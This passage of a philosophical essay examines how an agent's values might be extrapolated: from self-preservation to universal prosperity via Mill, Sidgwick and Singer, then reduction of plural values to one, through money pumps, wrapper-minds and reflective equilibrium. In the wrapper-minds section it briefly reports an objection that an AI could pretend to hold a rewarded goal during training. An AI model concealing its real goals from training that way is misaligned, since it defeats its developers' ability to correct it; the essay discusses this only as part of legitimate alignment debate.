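This step changes whose good counts and replaces avoiding a harm with promoting a good. An agent could make either change without the other, so there are four possible values, which two cases are enough to tell apart. In the first, the agent could cross a river, with a 1% chance of drowning, to reach land so rich that its own gain would make up for the risk, but nobody else would benefit. In the second, the agent could save a drowning stranger by taking the same risk for no reward.

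| Value | Cross to the rich land? | Save the stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid my own death | No | No |
| Promote my own prosperity | Yes | No |
| Avoid anyone's death | No | Yes |
| Promote everyone's prosperity | Yes | Yes |

The agent arrived at "avoid death" by looking for something that all its old goals affected. The same method can't produce human prosperity, because keeping away from wolves greatly affects whether the agent dies but barely affects how well strangers live. If the agent is just as frightened of wolves when nobody depends on it, that is further evidence that the fear was not for other people's sake.

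Moving from avoiding death to living well is easier to defend. Death is bad for most people largely because of the life they miss, and an agent that sees no value in a thousand years of unconsciousness seems to agree. But an agent can stop avoiding a harm once the danger has passed, whereas it could always prosper more. People also weigh the two differently. Many would refuse a coin toss between dying and living five times as well, but an agent that maximised expected prosperity would accept, because 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, which is more than the 1 it has now.

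Widening concern from one's own survival to the prosperity of all therefore requires a separate argument. The best-known arguments for it are mostly about what people ought to value, which may differ from what they valued before.

### Mill's proof

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Each person desires their own happiness, so he infers that each person's happiness is a good to that person and that the general happiness is "a good to the aggregate of all persons". He then argues that people desire nothing else for its own sake, because anything they come to want in that way, such as virtue, has become part of their happiness. He concludes that happiness is the sole end of human action and that promoting it is the test of right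 conduct.

The comparison with visibility looks like a blunder, since "visible" means that people can see a thing, while "desirable" means that they ought to desire it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) replies that Mill claims only to have evidence that happiness is desirable, because if it were not, all of humanity would have made the same huge mistake. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, develops a fuller version of this defence from earlier commentators. On this reading, Mill thinks that when someone desires a thing, it appears good to them, and how things appear is some evidence of how they are.

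This evidence applies only to the person who has the desire. On the standard reading, which Orsi follows, Mill has to show that a person's own happiness is desirable as far as that person is concerned, that nothing else is, and that the general happiness is desirable too. The last step requires agent-neutral value, which gives everybody reasons to care about a good, while the first needs only agent-relative value, which gives one person special reasons to care about it. As Orsi points out, if your desire for your happiness were evidence to me that your happiness is desirable, Mill would not need the last step.

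Mill spends half a sentence on this step, and critics have long accused him of the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a whole has some property because its parts do. *Mill's argument for the greatest happiness principle* (Skinner, 2012) gives the example of porcelain, which breaks easily even though it consists of atoms, which are hard to break. According to a classic statement of the charge, which Seth (1908) quotes, Mill's argument would work if all human minds "were to be rolled into one", but the aggregate of all persons is nobody. Sidgwick makes a similar point about desires in *Methods of Ethics*. If each of a hundred villagers wants only their own dinner, nobody wants the whole village to be fed, even though someone wants each dinner.

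Mill rejected this interpretation in a letter of 1868. He said he meant only that since A's happiness is a good, B's is a good, and so on, the sum of them must be a good, not that each person's happiness is a good to everyone else. This avoids the fallacy but drops the words "to that person". Someone who already agrees that A's happiness is good from any point of view can easily accept that the sum is good too, but an egoist agrees only that A's happiness is good for A.

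The most defensible reading of Mill's proof does not derive concern for all from self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill can be taken to assume that prudence is partial and so aims at the agent's own happiness, while morality is impartial and so aims at happiness as such. This reading rescues the proof, although one could still ask whether utilitarianism is the best way of being impartial. It does not help the agent in the running example, which asked what it had wanted when it ran from the wolf. The answer to that question is prudential, whereas an agent that asked what morality requires might arrive at the general happiness.

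### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick tried to supply the missing premise, starting from prudence. A person's good on the whole consists of goods at different times, and there is no reason to care less about one of them merely because it comes later, though there may be if it is uncertain. Universal good similarly consists of the goods of different individuals. From what Sidgwick calls the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than another's equal good. He adds that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not merely at one part of it. So each of us ought to give another person's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about.

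The parallel has some force against an agent whose value is "avoid death", because that value already makes it care about more than the present moment. When it is hungry and refuses rotten meat, it gives up a pleasure now for the sake of whoever will wake up in its body tomorrow. Sidgwick asks why, if the self is only a connected series of feelings, as Hume thought, one part of the series should be concerned with another part any more than with somebody else's feelings. The egoist will reply that tomorrow's stomach ache will be their own. Most people feel this way, but it is hard to explain why the difference between persons should matter so much if the difference between times doesn't matter at all.

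Even so, Sidgwick thinks the argument works only on an egoist who implies that his happiness is good from the universe's point of view, for example by saying that nature designed him to seek it. The utilitarian can then reply that other people's equal happiness must be just as good. The argument fails against an egoist who says only that his own happiness is the ultimate end for him. The utilitarian can still show him that helping others makes him happier, but the egoist will then hold their happiness as an instrumental goal, and will drop it when he finds a safe way to cheat.

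The agent's fear of wolves resembles the second egoist's attitude, since it includes no opinion about the universe. The agent began this step with the thought "Not dying is good", which either egoist could have. If it means "good for me", it leads the agent to value its own prosperity. If it means "good, whoever benefits", the agent has already widened its concern without noticing.

In his final chapter Sidgwick admits that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he can't see how to prove that it should not determine a person's ultimate aim. Shaver (2020) reads this passage as defending only egoism's presupposition that separate individuals exist. But Sidgwick also held that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end, and he found the principle of benevolence as evident as an axiom of arithmetic. These principles would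 never conflict if something, such as a just God, ensured that doing one's duty always served one's own interest. Sidgwick found no intuition that this is so. Without that assurance, he thought, practical reason is "divided against itself" whenever duty and self-interest conflict, and non-rational impulses have to settle the matter. In an earlier, bleaker version of the ending, quoted in *Essays on Henry Sidgwick* (1992), the "Cosmos of Duty" is reduced to a chaos.

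Moore thought it absurd to call egoism rational, and complained in *Hedonism* that Sidgwick never defines what it is for something to be the ultimate rational end "for himself". Perhaps nothing can be good only for one person, but an agent doesn't need a theory of rational ends to find out what it cared about. Moore's complaint doesn't change the fact that the agent's own death mattered to it in a way that the deaths of strangers did not.

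Impartiality also does little to determine what an agent should promote. Sidgwick notes that his principle of prudence fits any account of a person's good, and that equating universal good with universal happiness takes a separate argument. If an agent that values only survival becomes impartial, it will try to keep everyone alive. It would still have to decide what staying alive is for before it could aim at everyone's prosperity.

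### The expanding circle

A different argument starts from motives that are already partly about other people. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, argues that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and members of one's community, and that reasoning turned it into a consciously chosen ethic. People who live in a group have to justify their conduct to one another, and saying "it suits me" persuades nobody else, so they look for reasons a disinterested person could accept. As the Prindle Institute's *Demographics, Refugees, and Immigration* explains, the same reasoning then leads people to question the line between their tribe and outsiders. A hunter who has conceded that being himself doesn't entitle him to more meat than his neighbour will find it awkward to argue that being "one of us" entitles his neighbour to more than a stranger.

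In a passage reproduced in Animal Ethics' *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), Singer says that the circle of concern has grown from the family and tribe to the nation and race, and is beginning to include all human beings. He thinks the only justifiable place for it to stop is when it includes every creature that can feel pleasure or pain. If so, concern should extend beyond human prosperity. An agent that wants to stop there needs a reason for favouring its own species that it could not have used earlier to favour its own tribe, or itself.

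But reasoning may stop sooner than Singer expects. The hunter could adopt the rule that everyone should favour their own tribe. He could defend this rule to strangers, who have tribes too, and still give his neighbour more meat. Singer does allow an impartial morality to make room for people's preference for their kin, but only because people naturally care more about them, not because kinship matters in itself. Singer also writes that "reason can master our genes", but his argument does not move anyone who feels no need to justify themselves to outsiders, and consistency alone will not make them feel that need.

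The running example poses a simpler problem, because fear of wolves is not altruism and Singer's circle of concern cannot grow from it. If the agent also sits up with its sick child, Singer's account plausibly explains how that care could extend to other people's children and eventually to everyone. The agent's concern for human prosperity would then be an extension of parental love and have very little to do with its fear of wolves.

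In *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, Felis gives selection a larger role in widening concern. Kin selection, reciprocal altruism and group selection extend what is of value to an organism to include some other organisms, and cultural selection extends it, in a certain respect, to every other human. But Felis equates what is of value to an organism with what benefits its fitness, and something can benefit an agent's fitness without the agent ever having wanted it.

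### What evolution could discredit

If people's self-concern and love of kin come from natural selection, they might not deserve to be carried forward. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, introduce evolutionary debunking arguments with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have grounds for it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it shaped our values without tracking moral truth.

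Sharon Street (2006) applied the argument to values in general. Ancestors who felt they had reason to protect their children left more descendants, whether or not they had such a reason. If moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that selection favoured matched them. Reflection can't easily correct the error, because people assess some of their values by relying on others, which selection also shaped. Street concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. She defends a form of constructivism, in which moral truths are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes.

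Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) replied that evolutionary debunking does not undermine universal benevolence. Natural selection readily explains why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone would think that a stranger's good counts equally, since creatures that acted on this belief would have lost out to those that didn't. They think it more likely that people grasp the principle by reason, as they grasp mathematics. Egoism then loses its support, because selection can explain it, and the conflict between egoism and benevolence that troubled Sidgwick goes away.

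Guy Kahane (2014) answered with a dilemma. Benevolence directs people to promote well-being, so it depends on beliefs about what well-being is, and selection explains the belief that suffering is bad at least as easily as it explains partiality. If the debunking argument works, it also removes that belief, leaving benevolence with nothing to promote. If the belief can be defended, partiality may be open to the same defence. For example, the belief might be defended on the grounds that people feel directly that suffering is bad, but a mother may feel just as directly that her own child matters more to her than a stranger does.

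The dispute is about justification, but it also creates a problem for faithfulness to the original motives. Benevolence escapes debunking only if it did not grow out of evolved attachments, but then it can hardly be what those attachments were about. The agent can't claim that human prosperity was the purpose behind its fear and also defend that goal as independent of the fear. Singer's earlier account keeps more of the original motives but is more exposed to debunking. He has since moved in the other direction, and in the 2011 preface to his book he describes himself as more open to objective truth in ethics than he was thirty years before.

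Dale and Saad ask what the debate means for people who want to give AI systems human values and must choose which ones. They consider arguments against all values at once the least plausible, since rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than overhauling most of one's beliefs. Narrower arguments leave more options for developers, who could correct the suspect values, rely on others that the argument doesn't undermine, or find a principle for acting under moral uncertainty. One narrow argument would undermine the belief that humans have a special moral status, leaving open how much humans matter compared with AIs. That would be a problem for anyone whose final value is specifically human prosperity.

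Debunking threatens judgements more than bare desires. An agent that simply wants to live is not claiming that its life matters from any point of view but its own, so it can learn exactly why selection gave it that desire and still want to live.

### One thought too many

Even if impartial benevolence is correct, an agent that acts on it may have the wrong motive, as the patient in Stocker's example discovers when he learns that his friend visited him out of duty. Bernard Williams made a related objection in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). A man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought that she was his wife would be enough. An agent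 that has exchanged all its attachments for human prosperity would need a further thought, because it would have to consider whether saving the other person, who might be a surgeon, would contribute more to that prosperity.

Consequentialists answer that a general value can approve of particular attachments without replacing them. In *A System of Logic* (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Mill calls happiness "the justification, and ought to be the controller, of all ends", but not the sole end. He wants people to cultivate feelings that sometimes make them sacrifice happiness in a particular case, provided that more happiness results overall. Sidgwick thought that even someone aiming at universal good should mostly look after a limited number of people close to them. Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a husband who acts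 out of love, without calculating, but who would change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible. The hospital visitor could likewise visit out of friendship, having concluded years ago that friendships make the world better.

The same reply applies to the fear of wolves. A concern for everybody's prosperity would leave that fear mostly unchanged, because each person is usually best placed to keep themselves from being eaten.

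However, the approval lasts only while the facts support it. Mill and Sidgwick could believe that people did the most good close to home because people then knew little about distant strangers and could do little to help them. According to the encyclopedia's entry, modern communications and efficient relief agencies have weakened this defence. The visitor's train fare might now do more good abroad. Allport's mother stood by her criminal son after she had lost everything because of him. Her loyalty would probably not have passed a review of whether it did the most good, and a love that depends on passing such a review differs from hers.

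The reply also doesn't help an agent that has already replaced its attachments, like the one in the running example. Mill's controller needs other ends to control, and Railton's husband must already love his wife.

### Loss or improvement

Moving from "avoid my death" to human prosperity only partly passes the agreement test, because the two values favour different actions when the wolf is heading for strangers whom the agent could save. The step does worse on the transfer test. If researchers need a volunteer for a trial that has a one in three chance of killing the agent and will save thousands of lives, the old value favours refusing and the new one favours volunteering. The step also fails the object test in two ways, because it changes the beneficiary from the agent to everyone and the aim from survival to prosperity.

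The result of the endorsement test depends on what else the agent cared about. An agent that had only feared for itself could follow every step of Sidgwick's argument and, like his second egoist, reasonably decline to accept its conclusion. A parent who already felt uneasy about the neighbours' hungry children might welcome it. Even then, she could accept the new value as better than her old one without believing it was what she had wanted all along.

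Whether failing the object test is a loss depends on one's view of morality. If people have reason to promote everyone's good whatever they happen to want, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe, then caring only about oneself was a mistake, and an extrapolation shouldn't preserve it. On a constructivist view such as Street's, no standard exists apart from what people already value, so the change is an improvement only if the agent's other attitudes support it. An agent that had only fears for its own safety has lost what it cared about. Sidgwick's position lies between these, since he thought that reason supports the wider concern but can't show the egoist to be wrong. All three views are compatible with the fact that the agent originally ran from the wolf to save itself.

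## Reducing several values to one

The last step of the extrapolation turns everything else the agent values, such as its friends and music, into a means to human prosperity. None of the earlier steps requires this, so it needs its own argument.

Value monism is the view that only one thing is good for its own sake, and value pluralism is the view that several things are. Mill argued for a single final standard in *A System of Logic*. He reasoned that if there were several ultimate principles, one might approve an action that another condemned, and people would need a more general principle to decide between them. Another argument is that a simple theory covers more cases, although its answers may add something that was not in the old values. A third argument, common in writing on AI safety, is that an agent with unranked goals can end up worse off by its own standards.

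### Trades that leave an agent worse off

Suppose a woman cares about her health and her friendships, and has never decided how much one matters compared with the other. She prefers one home to another only if it is at least as good for both values and better for one of them. She gives each of three homes a score out of 10 for each value.

| Home | Health | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cottage by the sea | 8 | 2 |
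| City flat near her friends | 2 | 9 |
| Damp cottage by the sea | 7 | 2 |

She has the dry cottage, and a letting agent offers to swap it for the flat. She prefers neither, so she may well accept. The letting agent then offers to swap the flat for the damp cottage. Again she prefers neither, and she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with a home that is worse for her health than the one she started with and no better for her friendships. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley credits the philosopher Ruth Chang with this pattern of trades. Philosophers call it a money pump, because someone could use it to extract money from the person trading.

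The woman can protect herself by scoring each home as U = 0.6 × health + 0.4 × friendship. The dry cottage gets 5.6, the damp one 5.0 and the flat 4.8, so she refuses the first swap, from the dry cottage to the flat. If she reverses the weights, the flat gets 6.2, the dry cottage 4.4 and the damp one 4.0, so she accepts the first swap but refuses the second, from the flat to the damp cottage. Both sets of weights keep her out of the damp cottage, and she still values health and friendship for their own sake.

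The argument therefore gives her a reason to rank her options consistently, but no reason to value only one thing. It also answers Mill's demand for an umpire, because the weights settle conflicts between her values. U is a score, not a third thing she wants, just as a decathlon's points total is not an eleventh event.

Her preferences could also form a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the difference in salary is $500, but the higher salary when the difference is $1,000. So he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. Starting with the full professorship, he pays the dean $20 to become an assistant professor, $20 more to become an associate, and another $20 to get his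 first contract back, for a total loss of $60.

An academic who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this by refusing one of them, so Gustafsson changes the order. The dean first offers the full professorship for $20, which would end the matter. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, then the assistant post, and if he refuses everything he keeps the full professorship for nothing. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take the assistant post over the full one. Knowing this, he would take the associate post at the offer before. His choice at the first offer is therefore between paying $20 to be a full professor and ending up as an associate, so he pays for something he could have kept for free. A fixed exchange rate between rank and money would have prevented the loss while still letting him care about both.

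The general result behind these arguments is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. None of the axioms restricts what the agent may care about. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in its place. Continuity, roughly, rules out anything being infinitely better or worse than something else.

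However, someone who maximizes a formula containing two values can still neglect one of them. Suppose the woman has ten free hours, and each hour adds a point to either health or friendship. Under 0.6 × health + 0.4 × friendship, ten hours of exercise score 6 and an even split scores 5, so she never sees her friends. If each extra hour on one thing adds less than the last, as in U = 0.6√health + 0.4√friendship, her best plan is about 6.9 hours of exercise and 3.1 with friends. Both formulas are consistent, so she can't use consistency to decide which one is faithful to how she cared about her friends.

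### Values without fixed weights

A pluralist may also doubt that the right weights exist. W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) lists several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for harm one has done and helping others, but offers no formula for weighing them. Ross imagines a case where keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001. If only the total mattered, the extra unit would justify breaking the promise, and Ross doubts that it does. But his view is compatible with a consistent ranking, because a sensible person might be able to rank the options in every case without being able to state a rule.

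Chang doubts that two options must be equally good whenever neither is better. In an example adapted from Thornley, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they valued the two equally, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer it, but many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

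Chang argues that such options can still be comparable, and calls them "on a par". Mozart was plainly more creative than a terrible sculptor. A series of slightly better sculptors could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. If a small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither seems better and they don't seem exactly equal.

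Arguments by small steps are risky, since a similar one seems to prove that no number of grains makes a heap. It may simply be vague which artist was more creative. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* draws a related distinction about a person choosing between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or it may be indeterminate what they prefer. If the woman's preferences are indeterminate, her weight for health might lie between 0.4 and 0.7, with no fact about exactly where. The dry cottage beats the flat only if the weight is above 7/13, or about 0.54, so there would be no fact about which home is better for her.

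Ruthenis, replying to Ngo's *Value systematization*, pointed out that people with conflicting principles eventually act, and inferred that one principle must have scored higher. But people who have to choose can choose arbitrarily. The extra-dollar test is better evidence, and it often suggests that there was no score.

The woman can leave her values unranked and still avoid the damp cottage. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Since she has given up the dry cottage, she refuses the damp one. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. It also never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can predict her own later choices.

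Gustafsson rejects this kind of solution because he thinks a rational choice depends only on the options still open. On that principle, the woman in the flat should treat the damp cottage the same way whether or not she once had the dry one. Ignoring the past is usually sensible, since people who dwell on past losses often add to them. But here, remembering the dry cottage would save her from a loss without requiring her to give up anything she prefers.

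Gaps in her preferences cause more trouble when she faces risk. Suppose a coin toss will give her either 10 for health and 0 for friendship or the reverse, and the alternative is a certain 4 for each. The toss averages 5 for each value, so on the usual way of extending incomplete preferences to gambles, she should prefer it. Yet she prefers neither possible result of the toss to the certain option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this conflict is general. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, they cannot satisfy both independence and the plausible principle that one gamble is preferable to another only if some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second. Fixed weights avoid the problem. If health has a weight of 0.6 and friendship 0.4, the result with 10 for health scores 6, and the certain option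 scores only 4.

So weights are useful, but that doesn't show that the woman had them before she started reflecting. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people have no universal scale of value, and can compare options only with respect to something more specific, such as a current goal. She might be able to rank the three homes as places to recover from pneumonia, and as places to spend Christmas, but not overall. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest representing values with several numbers, or with ranges, and studying when people put them on one scale. If they are right, an agent that settles on one set of weights for every purpose has made a decision about its values, and shouldn't describe it as a discovery.

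### Goals that share no purpose

Some goals have no apparent connection, such as a person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma, Ruthenis's example in *Value Formation*. The agent keeps both goals, which Ruthenis calls disjunction, and may find a connection later. Perhaps the person likes both bittersweet fruit and lists without the comma because they enjoy ambiguity. Ruthenis offers this only as speculation and says that human values may never converge in this way.

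When unrelated goals conflict, the agent in this model adds up the strengths of all its goals and tries to keep the expected total low. Each goal is stronger the further it is from its target. This amounts to another set of weights. Ruthenis nevertheless thought that separate goals waste time and work against each other, so efficiency pushes a mind towards one objective. This is plausible for goals that often compete, but a person has little to gain from merging a goal about fruit with one about commas.

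An agent can also become more efficient by dropping a value instead of merging it into another. Ruthenis's example is a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Suppose the thrill has a strength of 1, while the money and power he would lose have a combined strength of 9. Since the thrill never outweighs them, he can save effort by getting rid of the urge, and he will act as before. But the same reasoning can remove a value that would have mattered later. Work may outweigh a busy person's love of music every day for twenty years, and dropping that love would then change how they spend their retirement.

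In a comment on *Value systematization*, Ruthenis later abandoned the claim that agents would replace their values for such reasons. If an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake and discovers that a simple W generates all three, it has no reason to start caring about W instead. It may plan in terms of W when it is short of time, but it will keep checking that X, Y and Z are being satisfied. To replace them with W, it would need a separate desire for tidy values, strong enough to override X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that general values give clearer answers, which is a good reason to clarify a vague value but doesn't explain why a clear one should be replaced.

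A related dispute concerns wrapper-minds, nostalgebraist's term for agents that use all their abilities to pursue one fixed goal. The stock example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), nostalgebraist argues that human values are different because people can come to love things they had never heard of, or lose their faith and regain it. On this view, people care about things as they appear in their model of the world, and since that model can change, their values must be revisable too.

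Vladimir Nesov replied that a fixed goal can be as complicated as human values, and could even be to carry out whatever a civilisation decides after long reflection. Quintin Pope thought that a human who maximised expected utility would act on a compromise among many values, rather than on a narrow idea of what people "really" want. Donald Hobson pointed out that changeable values are not necessarily better. For example, an AI could make paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, then switch to staples.

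These replies defend a single formula that might contain friendship, music and everything else a person cares about. They don't support an agent reducing all of these to prosperity. Another commenter, interstice, gave a reason for caution even about the formula. A society of bargaining individuals might outwardly act just like a mind with one goal, but a small mistake in writing down that goal could destroy everything of value, whereas individuals with slightly wrong values might still reach a good bargain.

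Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training would push an AI towards a single goal. If training rewards one thing across very varied situations, every other goal will sometimes distract the AI from it, so training will gradually remove those other goals. A commenter objected that an AI with a different goal could perform just as well by pretending to have the rewarded one, so training could not select between them. Ruthenis conceded that the original framing was probably wrong, and expected the real result to be more convoluted. Even if the argument works, the goals are removed by training, so it is not evidence that an agent reflecting on its own values would give them up.

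In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo instead treats an agent's goals as parties that bargain with each other. The wish to make one's values more systematic is one of these parties, and a mind ends up with a single goal when that party has overwhelming power. Weak or old goals can keep some influence because they secured it early. Ngo describes honouring the wishes of his younger selves, which is usually easy for an adult with more knowledge and money.

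Such a coalition might reject the independence axiom. Ngo notes that bargains between agents arguably should. Suppose health and friendship have equal claims on a free evening. A coalition may consider a coin toss fairer than giving the evening to either outright. An agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both outcomes, because the toss's expected utility can't exceed the utility of the better outcome.

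Ngo acknowledges that nothing obvious enforces these agreements. An adult may feel strong pressure to break a promise he made as an ignorant child. Ngo tentatively answers that people who want their future selves to respect their wishes have a reason to respect the wishes of their past selves. One commenter supported the proposal with the example of the Persian and Roman empires, which held together partly by respecting local traditions. Another complained that Ngo hadn't said what a goal is, or why coalitions would form except to avoid the problems of other designs. The complaint is fair, because although a political conviction may be able to argue for itself, it is hard to see how a liking for bittersweet fruit would negotiate. Ngo admits that the idea is less plausible for simpler goals.

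### Making an end more specific

Reflection can also move in the opposite direction, by making a goal more specific. In *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962), Aurel Kolnai disputed the traditional view, usually credited to Aristotle, that people deliberate only about means. David Wiggins developed a similar idea in the 1970s. Someone who wants an interesting holiday usually needs to decide what would count as one, rather than find out what causes interesting holidays or what higher purpose they serve.

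Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) gives a fuller account. A person specifies an end by adding details about what, when, how or with whom. Roughly, anything that achieves the specified end must also achieve the original. This can resolve some conflicts without assigning weights to the values involved. The woman choosing a home might decide that friendship, for her, means seeing her two closest friends every month. A dry cottage near a railway station would then satisfy both values, health and friendship.

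An agent that wants to avoid death could do the same. It asks what kind of staying alive it cares about, rather than what staying alive is good for, and decides on "stay alive and able to recognise my friends". Anything that achieves this also avoids death. The agent still runs from wolves, but it can now refuse the thousand years of permanent unconsciousness. It still cares about its own life, and its friends still matter for their own sake. If it had reduced everything to human prosperity, it would have to die whenever its death did more good, and keep its friends only while they were useful.

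Specification is also problematic because the original end seldom determines the details. "Keep my body alive" is also a specification of "avoid death", and it favours accepting the thousand years. Richardson answers that a good specification fits well with a person's other ends, which leaves room for people to choose differently. An agent that specifies badly may also abandon something it cared about. For example, if it would once have fought to stay alive even with severe dementia, its new end gives it no reason to.

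Value concretisation also makes an agent's values narrower, but it can happen without reasoning. Ngo suggests that a person who wanted a successful career may gradually come to care about one particular ambition, and a person who valued friendship in general may come to care about particular friends. Someone who has specified their idea of success as running a certain theatre still knows why they wanted to run it and can look for another if it closes, whereas someone whose value has merely narrowed may want only that theatre. Narrowing is hardly a loss in friendship, since few people want their friends to see them as replaceable.

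Narrower values can also be clear for the wrong reasons. *Value Capture* describes how people adopt as their own values the measures institutions use, which favour whatever is easy to count on a large scale. A doctor who wanted to help patients might come to care about the number she sees in a day. Her new value would be precise and easy to share with colleagues, but it would leave out much of what she meant by helping.

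Ngo also thinks that narrowing can complete a reduction. Suppose an agent has brought ten of its eleven values under prosperity, and only its love of music doesn't fit. That one value now makes the whole set look much more complicated. An agent that prizes simplicity therefore has a strong incentive to drop it, even though music is no less important to the agent than before.

### The test that reduction fails most often

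Reduction often passes the agreement test, because health, friends and music usually do contribute to prosperity. It may also pass the endorsement test, if the agent was tired of conflicts between its values. The object test is the one it fails most often, because an agent that valued two different things for their own sake and now values only one thing must have stopped valuing at least one of the two for its own sake.

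Ngo gives the example of a person who strongly values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever it is useful. On most days this person still tells the truth, so the transfer test visibly fails only when a lie would help. But the object of concern changed as soon as the person began to value honesty only as a means.

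Reduction can pass the object test if the old values were the same value under two names. For example, someone might discover that her dislike of parties and her dislike of open-plan offices were both a dislike of noise. On Mill's view, virtue can also remain an end in itself as a part of happiness. But if people value the parts of happiness separately, an agent that values only happiness still has several values and must weigh them against each other.

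## Reflective equilibrium as a way of adjusting goals and principles

An agent that has reduced its values to human prosperity may still mind giving up music. Since music now matters to it only as a means, it has little reason to take that reaction seriously. Under reflective equilibrium, the reaction would be a reason to reconsider the general value.

The method began in logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that a good rule yields the particular inferences people accept, while a good inference follows the rules people accept. People should amend a rule if it yields an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular, but thought rules and inferences can justify each other by agreeing.

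In a 1951 article, Rawls proposed a similar procedure for ethics, which tested principles against the moral judgements of competent people. He named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls admitted only considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He also set aside judgements in which people have little confidence.

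These conditions are awkward for the agent in the running example, because its original goals were fears. Judgments it makes with a wolf in front of it don't qualify. A calm judgment by the fire that it should keep away from wolves would qualify, but its theory of what the fear was for may already have influenced that judgment. Other philosophers, such as David Lewis, would admit any opinion at the start and use the method itself to decide which to keep. That suits an agent that wants to reconstruct its fears more than correct them.

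### Letting cases correct the principle

Suppose the agent proposes "avoid my own death" as its principle and compares it with its judgements. It judges that it should back away from a wolf behind thick glass, but the principle gives it no reason to. It thinks about the glass and gives up the judgement. Then it imagines jumping into a river to save its child, knowing that it will probably drown. The principle forbids this, but the agent is much surer that it should jump than it is of the principle, so it amends the principle to "avoid death for myself and my child, and put my child first".

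When the agent considers the neighbour's child, it may find that it would take a serious risk for them too, and amend the principle again. Its concern has widened because of what it already cared about, without any argument that favouring oneself is arbitrary. The widening may also stop. If the agent judges that it shouldn't take the same risk for a stranger beyond the mountains, that judgement conflicts with "promote everyone's prosperity", and the agent has to decide which to revise.

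With one-way generalising, by contrast, an agent that had replaced its goals with "avoid my own death" before it thought about the river would treat the urge to jump as a threat to its survival. Ngo's conservatism gives existing goals some protection, but in reflective equilibrium a judgement about a new case can also overturn a principle that fits all the earlier ones.

Reflective equilibrium works only if the agent's judgements are reasonably independent of its principle, since otherwise it would be checking the principle against itself. The order in which the agent considers the cases may also matter, as in the trolley experiments.

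### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a 1979 article, Norman Daniels developed Rawls's distinction between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, a person has found the principles that best fit their initial judgements and has changed only the few judgements that did not fit. To reach a wide equilibrium, they must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about matters such as psychology and personal identity. Nobody could consider all of these, so a wide equilibrium is an ideal that people can only approach.

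An agent that has settled on "avoid my own death" in a narrow equilibrium can ignore Sidgwick's question of why it should care more about its own future feelings than about anybody else's, but in a wide equilibrium it has to consider the question. If it finds no good answer, it may abandon its special concern for itself, even though all its initial judgements supported that concern. Rawls accepted that a person's sense of justice might undergo "a radical shift". Michael DePaul allows for conversions, for instance to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche. Catherine Elgin is more cautious and presumes in favour of people's initial views, so that nobody should give one up without a reason.

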